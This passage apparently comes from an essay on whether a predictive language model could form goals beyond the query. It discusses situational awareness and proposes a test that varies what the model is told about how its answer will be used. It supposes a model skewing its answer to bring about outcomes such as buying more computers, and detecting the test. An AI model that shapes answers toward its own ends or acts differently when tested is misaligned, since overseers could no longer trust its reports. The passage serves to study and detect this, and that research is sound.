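To steer events outside the query, the network would also need the ingredients described earlier, including an understanding of how its outputs affect the world and a score that counts benefits beyond the query. A network can have a score that overrates simple or easily computed explanations without having either. Hubinger, Jermyn and their co-authors think training on text gives little direct reward for either, although they expect situational awareness, meaning a model's understanding of its own place in the world, to improve predictions eventually. One commenter thought they understated the value of situational awareness, because a model that understands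 how developers select their data can predict that data better.

An experiment could help distinguish a biased search score from a goal. Researchers could ask about a past event, such as which fault stopped a pump last year, so that the answer can't affect what happened. They would keep the evidence the same and vary only what they tell the network about how people will use its answer. In one version, a high probability that the bearing failed leads the factory to buy more computers, and in the other it has no effect. A biased score should produce the same wrong answer in both versions, as long as the added text doesn't otherwise affect the search. A network with a goal that the purchase would serve may change its answer, unless it detects the test.
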